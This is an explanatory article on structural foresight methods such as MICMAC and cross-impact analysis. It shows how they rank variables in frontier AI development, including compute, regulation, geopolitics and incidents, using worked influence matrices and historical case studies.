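# Identifying the key variables in frontier AI development without probability estimates

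## What does it mean to identify key variables without estimating probabilities?

Structured foresight is a family of methods for examining futures that nobody can predict with much confidence. Some of these methods identify a system's key variables, the factors that most influence the rest of it, without estimating how likely any particular future is. Experts judge how strongly each factor affects every other, and a calculation ranks the factors from these judgements. Researchers developed the best-known versions while studying nuclear power and electricity markets, but the methods can also be used to study frontier AI. That term usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and it has no fixed technical threshold.

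One question for such a method is whether compute supply, regulation or rivalry between states shapes frontier AI most. Compute supply means the chips, data centres and electricity available to AI developers. Each is a variable, a factor that can take different states. Chips can be scarce or plentiful, rules strict or loose, and governments hostile or cooperative. People can answer the question in quite different ways and talk past each other.

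### Forecasts, scenarios and influence rankings

Godet (1983), in *Prospective*, defines a forecast as an assessment, held with a stated degree of confidence, of how some quantity will develop by a given date. "There is a 70% chance that governments will restrict chip exports more tightly by 2030" is a forecast. Godet separates forecasts from projections, which only extend a past trend. A curve that extends today's growth in AI computing power to 2030 is a projection, and it becomes a forecast only when someone attaches a probability to it.

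A scenario describes what could happen. Godet defines it as a future situation and the course of events leading to it, which together must be coherent. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy group, defines it more mechanically as a combination of variables, each set to a particular value, often with a narrative attached. An example is "chips stay scarce, rivalry intensifies and governments license large training runs". Analysts can assign a probability to a scenario, but it doesn't need one.

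An influence ranking is built from an influence matrix, a square table of scores for how strongly each row variable acts on each column variable. The scores below run from 0 (no effect) to 3 (strong effect). They are illustrative and don't come from a study.

| Acting variable | Compute supply | Capabilities | Rivalry | Regulation | Influence (row sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute supply | – | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
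| Capabilities | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Rivalry | 3 | 1 | – | 2 | 6 |
| Regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 2 |
| **Dependence (column sum)** | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 17 |

A variable's influence is how strongly it acts on the others, measured by the sum of its row. Its dependence is how strongly the others act on it, measured by the sum of its column. Both totals here count only direct influence, the effect of one variable on another with nothing in between. Rivalry might also affect capabilities through compute supply, which would be indirect influence.

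On these scores, rivalry has the most influence on the whole system, with a row sum of 6 against 4 for compute supply and 2 for regulation. The capabilities column covers only influence on what AI models can do, and there compute supply scores 3 while rivalry and regulation score 1 each. So the table supports two defensible answers to what shapes frontier AI most. The answer is compute supply if "frontier AI" means the models, and rivalry if it also means the companies, governments and chips around them.

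The table contains no probabilities. If an expert's estimate of the chance that rivalry worsens rose from 10% to 90%, none of the scores would have to change, because each one describes how rivalry would affect the other variables, not how likely rivalry is to worsen.

Key variables are those that shape the system most, by the criterion of the method used. Godet looks for the variables that best explain how the system evolves, because a study may list several dozen and a team cannot examine all of them in depth.

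### Influential, uncertain or controllable

Compute supply is a plausible example of an influential variable. Training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips, so a lasting shortage would hold back capabilities whatever else happened.

The time left until transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of an industrial revolution) is an uncertain variable. Convergence Analysis lists it among the unknowns that people in AI governance cite most often. Uncertainty depends on what people know, so new evidence can reduce it without changing how the variable affects everything else.

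The existence of international AI safety standards is a controllable variable, because governments can choose whether to negotiate them. Convergence Analysis contrasts standards like these with rigid features of the world that no policy can alter, such as how general intelligence relates to agency. Whether a variable is controllable also depends on the actor. For example, a government can change the chip export rules it writes, but a start-up abroad has to treat them as fixed.

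A highly influential variable may be neither very uncertain nor easy to control. Godet uses the term *tendance lourde*, or "heavy trend", for a movement so steady that analysts can foresee its course, such as urbanisation. A heavy trend could rank first for influence, but that ranking would be of little help to a team deciding where to focus its research or where a minister could intervene. The influence matrix doesn't record uncertainty or controllability, so analysts have to assess them separately.

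### Where the methods came from

Cross-impact analysis, the oldest of these methods, was thoroughly probabilistic. It records how one event or state changes the prospects of another. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls developing it with Olaf Helmer in 1966. They began by asking whether forecasts could be based on people's perceptions of how future events interact. An early result was *Future*, a card game they made for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. Each card described an event and gave its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it affected other events, for example making one 10 percent more probable and another 15 percent less. In 1968 Gordon and a colleague named Hayward programmed the procedure, ran it many times and counted how often each event happened. Rochberg, Gordon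 and Helmer (1970), in *The Use of Cross-Impact Matrices for Forecasting and Planning*, presented the cross-impact matrix as a tool for planners as well as forecasters.

French researchers came to the influence matrix by a different route, through *la prospective*. *Prospective et prévision technologique* (Ancelin and Godet, 1983) credits Gaston Berger with this concept, which dates from the late 1950s. The term has no exact English equivalent, but it means a broad, largely qualitative study of several possible futures, undertaken in order to act on them. Within this school, Godet developed structural analysis, the family of methods that rank variables by influence and dependence. He and J.C. Duperrin built its best-known method, MICMAC, at France's atomic energy commission between 1972 and 1974. MICMAC finds indirect influence by multiplying the matrix by itself. An early application, begun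 in 1972, studied the future of French nuclear power using 51 variables.

In Godet's full scenario method, analysts use structural analysis early on to rank variables and pick out those that deserve attention. Experts then assign probabilities to hypotheses about those variables, and the analysts build a most probable scenario with contrasting ones around it. Only the ranking omits probabilities, so the French school is not a precedent for doing without them altogether.

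Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) uses no probabilities. It takes judgements about how the states of variables promote or hinder one another and searches for combinations of states that support each other. Weimer-Jehle (2023) writes in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* that he developed the method in 2001, in a study of the liberalisation of Europe's electricity markets, and published it in 2006. In *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, ZIRIUS, the developers' centre at the University of Stuttgart, recommends such methods for topics where people understand the connections only qualitatively and there are too many to think through unaided.

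The second condition is easy to meet. Weimer-Jehle points out that ten variables have 90 possible effects on one another and, if each can take three states, about 59,000 combinations. He contrasts this with psychological research suggesting that people can keep about seven interacting elements in mind, perhaps fewer. Herman Kahn, who introduced the modern scenario, thought that formal techniques got in the way of imagination and preferred to just think hard about the problem. The arithmetic is a fair objection to Kahn's view, but it shows only that unaided thought will miss things, not whether the scores that experts put into a matrix are any good.

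The older methods remain in wide use. Balouli (2026), in *MICMAC in Prospective and Foresight Studies*, counted 921 English-language journal articles on "MICMAC analysis" from 2016 to 2025, with the annual number rising from 26 to 197. Much of this work concerns sustainability and supply chains rather than the long-range foresight for which Godet designed the method.

### The case for leaving probabilities out

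Forecasters like to start with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Many of the largest questions about AI have no similar past events to count. Convergence Analysis gives the example of existential risk, where there are no past cases of humanity coming safely through the arrival of transformative AI or failing to. The argument is weaker for smaller questions, such as next year's compute supply, because forecasters can draw on records of chip production and past regulation.

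Godet argues that models fitted to past data cannot anticipate breaks in a trend, because these come from the changing behaviour of governments, companies and other actors. He recalls that in 1972 French energy policy assumed oil would keep getting cheaper until the early 1980s, an assumption that failed the following year. He adds that quantifying a problem favours whatever is easy to count. Leaving out the factor that turns out to matter is a worse mistake than a wrong estimate. Listing variables and asking about every pair of them helps prevent such omissions, but only for variables that somebody thought to list.

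Disagreement over probabilities can also stall a discussion. Convergence Analysis notes that forecasters and domain experts in one tournament on existential risks failed to converge on AI after months of debate. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 30% may still agree that compute supply strongly affects capabilities, which would let them start mapping the system. Whether they would agree is an empirical question, and experts can also disagree about whether a score should be 2 or 3.

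Probability estimates also have to be consistent with one another. Gordon works through a case in which experts give one event a 50% chance and another a 60% chance. Out of 100 imagined futures, the first event happens in 50 and the second in 60, so both must happen in at least 10 and at most 50. The probability of the first event, given that the second occurs, must therefore lie between 0.17 and 0.83, and any other value would contradict the experts' original estimates. A study with 40 events requires 1,560 such conditional judgements. An influence matrix of that size needs just as many entries, but no entry can contradict another, so the experts don't have to check them for consistency.

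They also miss what they would have learned from checking for contradictions, because an influence matrix accepts any set of scores. Gordon regards finding such contradictions as one of the main benefits of the exercise, since participants have to work out which of their beliefs was wrong.

Withholding probabilities also doesn't protect an analysis from false precision. Ancelin and Godet borrow an example from the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The equations *x* − *y* = 1 and *x* − 1.00001*y* = 0 give *y* = 100,000. Changing 1.00001 to 0.99999, a difference far smaller than the error in most economic data, gives *y* = −100,000. They use the example to criticize economic models that nobody has tested for sensitivity to their inputs, but it applies equally to a ranking computed from rough scores between 0 and 3.

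The deeper difficulty with the case is that novelty makes influence hard to judge too. If frontier AI has no precedent, nobody has watched regulation act on it over several decades. The best answer is probably that people can know something about a mechanism without knowing any frequencies. An engineer can explain why a shortage of chips slows the training of large models without knowing how likely a shortage is. This answer works well for compute supply but less well for the effect of rivalry on regulation, where the mechanism itself is in dispute.

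### The objection from choice

People usually want to identify key variables to help them make a decision, and decisions seem to need likelihoods. Suppose, in an invented example, that a government can fund one of two programmes. Programme A averts 10 units of harm if rivalry between states intensifies and none if it eases. Programme B averts 4 units either way. If *p* is the chance that rivalry intensifies, A averts 10*p* units on average, which is more than B only when *p* is above 40%. Ranking rivalry as the most important variable would give the government good reason to study it closely, but would not show whether *p* is above 40%.

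The government only needs to judge whether the probability here is above or below a threshold. If one programme did better in every scenario, it wouldn't need to judge likelihood at all. Convergence Analysis would like to find strategies of that kind but expects most to work in some scenarios and fail in others, in which case "we will have to decide which subset of scenarios is more likely". It therefore presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, useful partly for finding out which questions are worth forecasting. Godet's method similarly puts the ranking before the probabilities. On this view, an analyst can decide what to study without probabilities but needs at least rough ones to choose what to do.

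Some purposes require more than a rough likelihood. Salo, Tosoni, Roponen and colleagues (2022), in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argue that cross-impact methods without probabilities are problematic in risk assessment, which usually aims for an estimate that may overstate the true risk but must not understate it. A regulator who has to show that the chance of a serious AI accident is below a set limit needs a numerical estimate of this kind, and neither an influence ranking nor a set of scenarios without probabilities provides one.

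## How does structural analysis rank variables by direct and indirect influence?

MICMAC ranks variables using only addition and multiplication, so the calculation can be done by hand for a small system. Most of the judgement comes earlier, when a team decides which variables to list and which of them act on which others, and the calculation uses those decisions as fixed inputs.

### Listing the variables and scoring the pairs

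Arcade, Godet and colleagues describe how a team draws up the list in *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*. Participants brainstorm, interview specialists and list everything inside or around the system that might affect how it develops. They split variables that combine two things, merge those that overlap and try to stay below about 80. They then write a glossary entry for each variable, with an agreed definition, its past trend and any hoped-for or feared breaks in that trend. The glossary helps prevent false disagreements. If one participant takes "regulation" to mean safety rules and another export controls, they may score it differently while agreeing about everything else.

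The team fills in the influence matrix one row at a time. For each pair, participants ask whether the row variable directly affects the column variable and enter 1 for a weak effect, 2 for an average one and 3 for a strong one. An empty cell counts as 0. The diagonal stays empty because, by convention, the method excludes a variable's effect on itself. With 70 variables, there are 4,830 pairs.

The team uses P, for potential, to mark influences that don't exist today but could appear later. Godet gives the example of new technologies for industry and agriculture, which may have little effect now but a large one in different circumstances. Analysts can run the calculation with and without the potential influences. In an AI study, a team might enter P for the effect of regulation on compute supply if no current law limits the size of data centres but legislators are debating one.

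People easily mistake other relationships for a direct influence, so Godet has the team ask three questions before entering a score. Does the effect run in the opposite direction? Does some other variable drive both variables? Does the effect pass through another variable on the list? The third question is especially important for the arithmetic because the later multiplication finds indirect routes, so a team that also scores such a route as a direct influence counts it twice.

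Most cells in the matrix should end up empty. Arcade and colleagues report that a satisfactory matrix is usually about 20% full. Duperrin and Godet filled only about 10% in the study for which they created MICMAC, described in *Méthode de hiérarchisation des éléments d'un système* (1973). They warned against reading too much into these percentages, since a few links can matter more than many. In their matrix, for example, energy production had very few links to society, but one of them led to material living standards.

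### A six-variable example

The calculation below is illustrative and doesn't come from a published study. It simplifies an informal list of influences that an AI forecaster drew up to help with writing scenarios. The calculation merges the list's separate entries for AI capabilities, control, alignment and interpretability into one variable, AI research, and leaves out cybersecurity and access to AI models. Each score is 1 where an influence exists and 0 where it doesn't, so the scores don't reflect how strong an influence is.

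Compute influences AI research because more chips allow faster work and larger models. AI research influences public opinion and the number and severity of AI incidents, and it influences geopolitics through military uses. Geopolitics influences compute, since a state in an arms race may gather its chips into one national project, and regulation, since the same state may be reluctant to restrict its own companies. Regulation can slow or encourage research, and measures such as export controls change relations between states. Incidents influence public opinion, and both influence regulation and geopolitics.

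| Acting variable | C | D | G | R | I | P | Influence (row sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (C) | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI research (D) | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Geopolitics (G) | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Regulation (R) | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Incidents (I) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Public opinion (P) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 2 |
| **Dependence (column sum)** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 13 |

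The direct ranking is crude because it leaves every variable except compute in a tie. AI research and incidents share first place with a score of 3, followed by geopolitics, regulation and public opinion with 2, and compute with 1. An analyst could use it to identify the two most influential variables, but would have to choose a third from the three tied at 2.

### Counting paths by multiplying the matrix

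AI research influences regulation only indirectly in this table. It acts on geopolitics, incidents and public opinion, and each of these acts on regulation. These are three paths of length two, where length is the number of arrows in a path.

Multiplying the matrix by itself counts such paths for every pair at once. SEMA's *Prospective et aide à la décision* (2009) explains why. SEMA was the French consultancy where Godet directed foresight studies in the 1970s, and the brochure's latest references date from 1979, so 2009 is probably only the year under which an archive lists it. If *M* is the matrix and mᵢⱼ is the score in row i and column j, then

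(M²)ᵢⱼ = Σₕ mᵢₕ mₕⱼ

The sum runs over every possible intermediate variable h. With 0/1 scores, the product mᵢₕ mₕⱼ is 1 if i acts on h and h acts on j, and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the number of two-step paths from i to j. For AI research and regulation, the sum is 3, with one path each through geopolitics, incidents and public opinion.

Longer paths work the same way, because every path of length k + 1 consists of one arrow from i to some variable h, followed by a path of length k from h to j:

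(Mᵏ⁺¹)ᵢⱼ = Σₕ mᵢₕ (Mᵏ)ₕⱼ

If the entries of Mᵏ count paths of length k, the entries of Mᵏ⁺¹ must count paths of length k + 1. Since the entries of M count paths of length one, the rule holds for every length.

*Indirect Influences* (Díaz, 2009) proves the more general version for matrices with graded scores, where each path contributes the product of its scores and entry (i, j) is the sum of those products. A path of two strong influences contributes 3 × 3 = 9, and a path of two weak ones contributes 1. Over four steps, the contributions are 81 and 1. The calculation thus treats "strong" as exactly three times "weak", although the participants may only have meant that one effect was larger than the other.

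A path can pass through the same variable more than once. In the example, compute → AI research → geopolitics → compute → AI research is a valid path of length four. Feedback loops therefore raise the scores of the variables in them and of any variable that leads into them.

Publications on MICMAC differ over what the final matrix counts. The fourth power of a matrix, for example, counts only four-step paths, as both SEMA and Díaz make clear, but Arcade and colleagues describe the final matrix as covering all paths up to the chosen length. To include the shorter paths, an analyst would have to add the lower powers of the matrix to the final one.

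To rank the variables, analysts add up each row of the chosen power. There is a shortcut for doing this by hand. A variable's row sum at any length equals the sum, one length earlier, over the variables it acts on directly. Public opinion acts on regulation and geopolitics, which each have a row sum of 2 in the original table, so its row sum at length two is 4. Incidents also act on public opinion, which adds another 2 and gives 6. Repeating this produces the following row sums:

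| Path length | Compute | AI research | Geopolitics | Regulation | Incidents | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 13 | 28 | 17 | 21 | 26 | 18 |
| 5 | 28 | 61 | 34 | 45 | 56 | 38 |

At path length two, compute and geopolitics are still tied, and at length three geopolitics is tied with public opinion. From length four onwards, the order stays AI research, incidents, regulation, public opinion, geopolitics, compute.

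### Why the order settles

The rows in this table total 13, 28, 58, 123 and 262, each roughly 2.1 times the one before. As the paths get longer, every variable's row sum comes to grow by nearly the same factor at each step, and after that the ranking no longer changes.

In matrix terms, the column of row sums at length k is Mᵏ**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. Some columns keep their proportions when multiplied by M, so that Mv = λv for some number λ. Mathematicians call such a column v an eigenvector and λ its eigenvalue. In the ordinary case the starting column of ones is a mixture of eigenvectors, c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, and therefore

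Mᵏ**1** = c₁λ₁ᵏv₁ + c₂λ₂ᵏv₂ + …

If λ₁ is larger in magnitude than every other eigenvalue, the term containing it outgrows the rest, and the row sums approach the proportions of v₁, the dominant eigenvector. In the example, λ₁ is about 2.116. AI research ends up with 23.1% of all paths, incidents with 21.2%, regulation with 17.2%, public opinion with 14.4%, geopolitics with 13.3% and compute with 10.9%. Public opinion and geopolitics have the closest shares, which helps to explain why they were the last pair to separate. The column sums settle for the same reason, with rows and columns exchanged.

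The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices without negative entries, guarantees such an eigenvalue if two conditions hold. A path of arrows must lead from each variable to every other, and the lengths of the loops must have no common divisor greater than 1. The example meets both conditions, the second because it has a loop of length two (geopolitics and regulation act on each other) and one of length three (compute → AI research → geopolitics → compute).

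Without these conditions, the method can give odd results. Díaz considers a chain in which each variable acts only on the next. With three or four variables, the fourth power of the matrix is all zeros, so MICMAC assigns every variable an indirect influence of zero, even though the first variable affects the ones after it. The same thing happens to individual variables in larger matrices. A variable might act directly on ten outcomes, but if none of those outcomes acts on anything else, its row sum falls from 10 to 0 in the squared matrix.

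A different problem arises when all the loop lengths share a divisor greater than one, because the ranking may then never settle. Suppose one variable acts on two others, and each of those acts only on it. At path length one, its row sum is 2 and the others' are 1. At length two, all three row sums are 2, and at length three, its row sum is 4 and the others' are 2. Because every loop has an even length, the first variable leads at every odd path length and ties with the others at every even one.

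PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, avoids both problems. Díaz explains that it adds a small artificial link between every pair of pages, which guarantees that the final scores exist. MICMAC makes no such adjustment. A study with dozens of variables and plenty of feedback will probably meet the conditions anyway, at least for its central variables, but an analyst should check.

Practitioners differ on how long the paths must be before the ranking stops changing. Arcade and colleagues say the order usually stabilises once the calculation includes paths of length four or five, and their software doesn't go beyond the ninth power of the matrix. SEMA says it usually stabilises at the eighth or ninth power. In Duperrin and Godet's study, 19 of 51 variables changed rank between lengths six and seven, two did between eight and nine, and none did between nine and thirteen. The speed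 depends on how much the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds the others and on how close the variables' final shares are, so there is no reason to expect the same length to be enough in every study.

The order settles because of the arithmetic of repeated multiplication, so a settled order doesn't confirm the ranking. The order from a matrix filled with enough random scores would normally settle too. Stability across powers also doesn't show whether long chains of influence matter in reality. Duperrin and Godet themselves wrote that the longer a loop is, the less it means, and when they later picked out individual loops to study, they kept only short ones, because in a long loop too much time passes between cause and effect. Yet they took their final ranking from loops of length thirteen, arguing that these include all combinations of shorter loops and so don't put short ones at a disadvantage.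 That is a reasonable reply about what the count contains, but it doesn't explain why an effect that needs thirteen steps should count as much as a quick one.

### Plotting influence against dependence

Analysts then plot each variable on a chart, with dependence on the horizontal axis and influence on the vertical axis. Lines through the averages divide the chart into four regions. In the example, the six row sums at length four total 123, as do the six column sums, so both averages are 20.5. The column sums are 16 for compute, 21 for AI research, 34 for geopolitics, 26 for regulation, 11 for incidents and 15 for public opinion.

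| Position | Usual label | Usual interpretation | Variables in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence, low dependence | Determinant | Conditions the rest of the system | Incidents |
| High influence, high dependence | Relay | Passes influence on, and may rebound on itself | AI research, regulation |
| Low influence, high dependence | Result | Reflects what happens elsewhere | Geopolitics |
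| Low influence, low dependence | Autonomous | Has few connections to the rest | Compute, public opinion |

Determinant variables sit at the top left of the chart. Arcade and colleagues consider them the most crucial, since most of the system depends on them. They add that such variables often belong to the wider environment, where nobody inside the system can control them. SEMA calls them *variables de commande*, or control variables, which could mislead a reader into thinking that someone controls them. The chart shows only that they have a strong influence on the system and are little influenced by it.

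Relay variables, at the top right, attract the most attention because of what Arcade and colleagues call a "boomerang effect". Any action on them spreads through the system and comes back, and may then strengthen or cancel the original push. Arcade and colleagues call relay variables near the diagonal "stakes", which powerful actors are likely to fight over, and those further towards the dependent side "targets", which a determined actor can try to move in a desired direction.

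Result variables, at the bottom right, respond to the others, so a planner would watch them to see how the system is changing. Autonomous variables are at the bottom left. Some are disconnected, but those that are more influential than dependent can serve as "secondary levers" for supporting measures. Godet warns that an autonomous variable may also be a heavy trend, which continues largely regardless of the other variables. Arcade and colleagues call variables close to the centre "regulating". These may play any of several minor roles.

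Analysts also look at the overall shape of the cloud of points. If the points lie close to the two axes in an L shape, causes and results are clearly separated, and analysts call the system relatively determined, meaning that it responds fairly predictably to changes in the determinant variables. If the points stretch along the diagonal, many variables are both causes and results, and the system is unstable.

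These readings go further than the scores justify. A matrix of 0s and 1s, or of grades from 1 to 3, doesn't record whether an influence increases or decreases the variable it acts on. A loop in which incidents lead to rules that prevent further incidents would stabilise a system, while a loop in which rivalry and faster research increase each other would destabilise it. Both loops raise influence and dependence scores in the same way. Duperrin and Godet marked influences as positive or negative in their 1973 matrix, but the versions that SEMA and Arcade and colleagues describe record only existence or strength. A position at the top right is a good reason to look for feedback, but the analyst has to examine the loops to find out whether that feedback is stabilising.

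The regions also have sharp borders, which can exaggerate small differences. In the example, AI research is a relay variable because its dependence is 21, just above the average of 20.5, and regulation is one because its influence is also 21. On the chart of direct totals, where the average is about 2.2, AI research has a dependence of 2 and counts as a determinant, while regulation has an influence of 2 and counts as a result. So two of the six variables change category when the analyst includes indirect influence, but both barely cross the border. It would be safer to say that AI research is the most influential variable and has middling dependence, and that regulation is somewhat influential and fairly dependent.

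### Interpreting the six-variable ranking

In this example, indirect influence mainly breaks ties. No variable overtakes one that ranked above it on direct influence. AI research moves ahead of incidents, regulation moves ahead of public opinion and geopolitics, and public opinion moves narrowly ahead of geopolitics.

AI research and incidents both act on geopolitics and public opinion. AI research also acts on incidents, and incidents also act on regulation. AI research therefore leads incidents as long as incidents have more influence than regulation, which they do at every length. At length four, AI research leads incidents by 28 to 26, the same margin of two by which incidents lead regulation at length three (12 to 10).

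Incidents come second in influence and have the lowest dependence of all, which at face value makes them the clearest example of a variable that drives the system from outside. This is plausible, since a serious accident could move public opinion, regulation and relations between states at the same time. But their dependence is low in large part because the example was simplified. In the longer list, wider access to AI models also affects incidents, because it gives malicious and careless people more opportunities. Leaving access out removed that arrow. The matrix also has no arrow from regulation to incidents, although safety rules presumably exist partly to prevent them. The example routes that effect through AI research.

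Compute comes last only because it has a single outgoing arrow. That arrow leads to AI research, the most influential variable in the system, so compute's row sum at each path length equals AI research's at the length one shorter. At length four, for instance, compute's row sum is 13, the same as AI research's at length three. In the long run, this limits compute to a little under half of AI research's total, however important chips may be. The 0/1 scores add to the problem by counting a decisive influence on AI research the same as a slight one. A second arrow, from compute to geopolitics, would give compute the same row as regulation and lift it to joint third.

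Compute also shows a limit of the usual argument for MICMAC. To show why indirect influence matters, Godet describes two groups of variables connected only through a variable b. Few arrows touch b, so its direct totals suggest that analysts can ignore it, but no influence can pass between the groups without it. Like b, compute has few arrows, one in and one out, but counting longer paths still leaves it in last place. Row sums measure how widely a variable's influence spreads, not how much influence the system would lose without it. A variable that links two groups rises in the ranking only if the variables beyond it have many onward connections.

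Only one pair of variables reverses order between the direct and indirect rankings. Two variables directly influence public opinion and only one directly influences compute, but over paths of length four compute is slightly more dependent, by 16 to 15. That one variable is geopolitics, the most dependent in the system, so everything that affects geopolitics also affects compute indirectly.

### What the original applications found

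MICMAC stands for *Matrice d'Impacts Croisés – Multiplication Appliquée à un Classement*, or "cross-impact matrix – multiplication applied to a ranking". In Duperrin and Godet's nuclear study, a multidisciplinary team agreed on the list of variables. The list covered energy production, society and the environment, and included a goal of energy independence and "fear of the atom".

Their calculation differed from the later standard. They first ranked the variables by their number of direct links, both incoming and outgoing. For the indirect ranking, they used the diagonal of the matrix powers, which counts the paths that start and end at the same variable. A high indirect rank therefore meant that a variable took part in many feedback loops, but not necessarily that it influenced the others more than they influenced it.

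| Variable in the nuclear study | Direct rank | Rank by loops |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to external effects such as noise and pollution | 5 | 1 |
| Accidental nuclear disaster | 26 | 15 |
| Problems finding sites for power stations | 32 | 19 |
| Waste and depletion of natural resources | 5 | 16 |
| Revolutionary invention or technological development | 10 | 29 |

Environmental variables gained most as a group, with five in the top 25 of the direct ranking and all nine in the top 25 of the indirect one. The number of energy system variables in the top 25 fell from eleven to seven. The team then kept 22 variables for further study. It decided where to cut off the list using the positions of four variables it had chosen in advance as targets, such as the development of fast reactors.

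The siting problem became the method's best-known success. Godet later wrote that the study had identified, almost ten years ahead, the kind of trouble that the electricity company EDF faced at Plogoff, a site in Brittany where local people fought a planned nuclear power station. Godet and SEMA both reported that the variable rose 22 places, from 32nd to 10th. In the 1973 report, however, it rose only 13 places, to 19th, according to both the table and the commentary, and the table lists pressure groups and direct action in 10th place. The other ranks quoted in the later accounts match the original, so a copying error seems more likely than a new calculation.

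The rise is real, but it is weak evidence that MICMAC can anticipate events, because Godet picked this variable out of 51 after the protests had happened. A fair test would follow all 22 variables the team kept, including any that turned out not to matter, and compare them with the variables specialists would have chosen without a calculation. The ranking also indicated only that siting deserved attention, not when or where opposition would break out.

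Revolutionary invention is harder to interpret, because its fall in rank received two different explanations. SEMA concluded that the energy system had so much inertia that a breakthrough would matter less than its direct effects suggested. Duperrin and Godet had instead blamed the variable's vague definition, which they hadn't managed to improve, and asked how anyone could know in advance that the unknown is essential. The ranks alone don't show which explanation is right. The variable had many direct links, and its fall shows only that comparatively few feedback loops ran through it. That could mean the effects of a breakthrough spread less far than people expect, as SEMA believed, or that the team couldn't say what would bring about an invention it hadn't specified. A team studying AI would find it just as hard to interpret the rank of an entry such as "unexpected research breakthrough".

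SEMA used the method again in the mid-1970s to study offshore oil, with about a hundred variables. Technical variables were very influential but also very dependent on political conditions outside the industry. SEMA concluded that companies should prepare to respond to outside demand rather than try to create growth through new technology, and that Norwegian shipowners had been wrong to expect a fleet of new platforms to set off an expansion. The variables' positions on the chart support the claim that politics strongly affects the industry, but the advice about platforms needs further evidence about how oil companies decide where to drill.

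Arcade and colleagues reproduce both rankings in full for another case, a study of an African country and its surroundings with 65 variables. Economic management capacity came first in both. Once the analysts counted indirect influence, the nature and quality of state intervention rose from 8th to 2nd, and the influence of the Western development model rose from 25th to 12th, the largest gain in the list. Inadequate land management fell from 27th to 47th. Nine of the top ten variables in the direct ranking stayed in the top ten, and civil society replaced agricultural policy.

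That fits the authors' general experience. They estimate that about 80% of the results of a structural analysis confirm what the participants already thought, and that the remaining 20% are counterintuitive and deserve closer study. They regard the agreement as partial validation of the method, but it is weak evidence because the participants supplied the scores, so the results will tend to match their beliefs. The surprises are more useful if somebody traces the paths behind them, as one can with compute's dependence on geopolitics in the six-variable example. SEMA likewise tells readers not to take MICMAC results literally. A variable that jumps twenty places in the ranking may have done so because of a chain of effects that everyone had overlooked, or because of one doubtful score near the start of many paths.

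## How easily does the ranking change?

The six-variable ranking depends on a formula, a set of arrows and a list of variables, and a careful analyst could have chosen any of these differently. The calculations below change them one at a time and, like the example itself, are illustrative.

### Other formulas

DEMATEL, short for Decision-making Trial and Evaluation Laboratory, dates from the early 1970s and starts from the same kind of influence matrix as MICMAC. Dong (2023), in *Study on the Identification of Financial Risk Path Under the Digital Transformation*, divides every score by the largest row sum to get a matrix N, and then in effect adds up all the powers of N:

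T = N + N² + N³ + … = N(I − N)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The short form on the right is correct because multiplying the sum by I − N cancels every term except N. The division keeps the sum finite and makes long paths count for less. In the six-variable example, the largest row sum is 3, but some analysts divide by the largest column sum if it is bigger, which here is 4. A one-step path then counts for 1/4, a two-step path for 1/16 and a five-step path for about 1/1,000.

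Díaz compares MICMAC, which counts paths of one fixed length, with three other formulas. (His matrices put the acting variable in the column, so his column sums correspond to the row sums used here.) One of them is his own proposal, PWP, which also adds up paths of every length:

T = (λM + λ²M²/2! + λ³M³/3! + …) / (e^λ − 1)

The analyst chooses λ. If λ is 1, a path of length two counts half as much as a direct arrow, a path of length three a sixth as much, and a path of length four a twenty-fourth as much. The heat kernel method uses almost the same series but also counts a path of length zero from each variable to itself. This adds the same amount to every row sum, so for any given λ the method ranks the variables in the same order as PWP.

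In Díaz's chain of four variables, MICMAC finds no influence over paths of length four, which shows why the choice of method can matter. PWP with λ = 1 gives the variables scores of 5/3, 3/2, 1 and 0, before division by e − 1. The first variable's 5/3 is the sum of 1 for its effect on the second variable, 1/2 for its effect on the third and 1/6 for its effect on the fourth. DEMATEL gives 3, 2, 1 and 0. Both methods rank the variables in the same order, which makes sense because a variable near the start of the chain affects more of the others.

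PageRank follows infinitely long paths. Before counting any paths, it adds its artificial links and rescales the scores so that each variable's outgoing influence adds up to 1. Every variable then has the same total influence, so the method can only rank dependence. In the chain of four, the dependence scores are 0.12, 0.21, 0.30 and 0.37. Nothing acts on the first variable, but it gets 0.12 because of the artificial links. An analyst can rank influence instead by reversing all the arrows, so that each variable divides its credit equally among the variables that act on it.

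The table shows the results of four of these formulas for the six-variable example. DEMATEL divides by 4, PWP uses λ = 1, and PageRank gives the real links a weight of 0.86, as Díaz suggests.

| Variable | MICMAC, length 5 | DEMATEL | PWP | PageRank, arrows reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 61 | 1.63 | 6.16 | 0.247 |
| Incidents | 56 | 1.53 | 5.69 | 0.159 |
| Regulation | 45 | 1.14 | 4.42 | 0.169 |
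| Public opinion | 38 | 1.02 | 3.81 | 0.111 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.95 | 3.47 | 0.183 |
| Compute | 28 | 0.66 | 2.65 | 0.130 |

MICMAC, DEMATEL and PWP give the same ranking. In this example, each variable's row sum is at least as large as that of the variable below it at every path length, so any formula that adds these row sums with positive weights must preserve the order. The agreement therefore results from the matrix, and DEMATEL does not independently confirm MICMAC.

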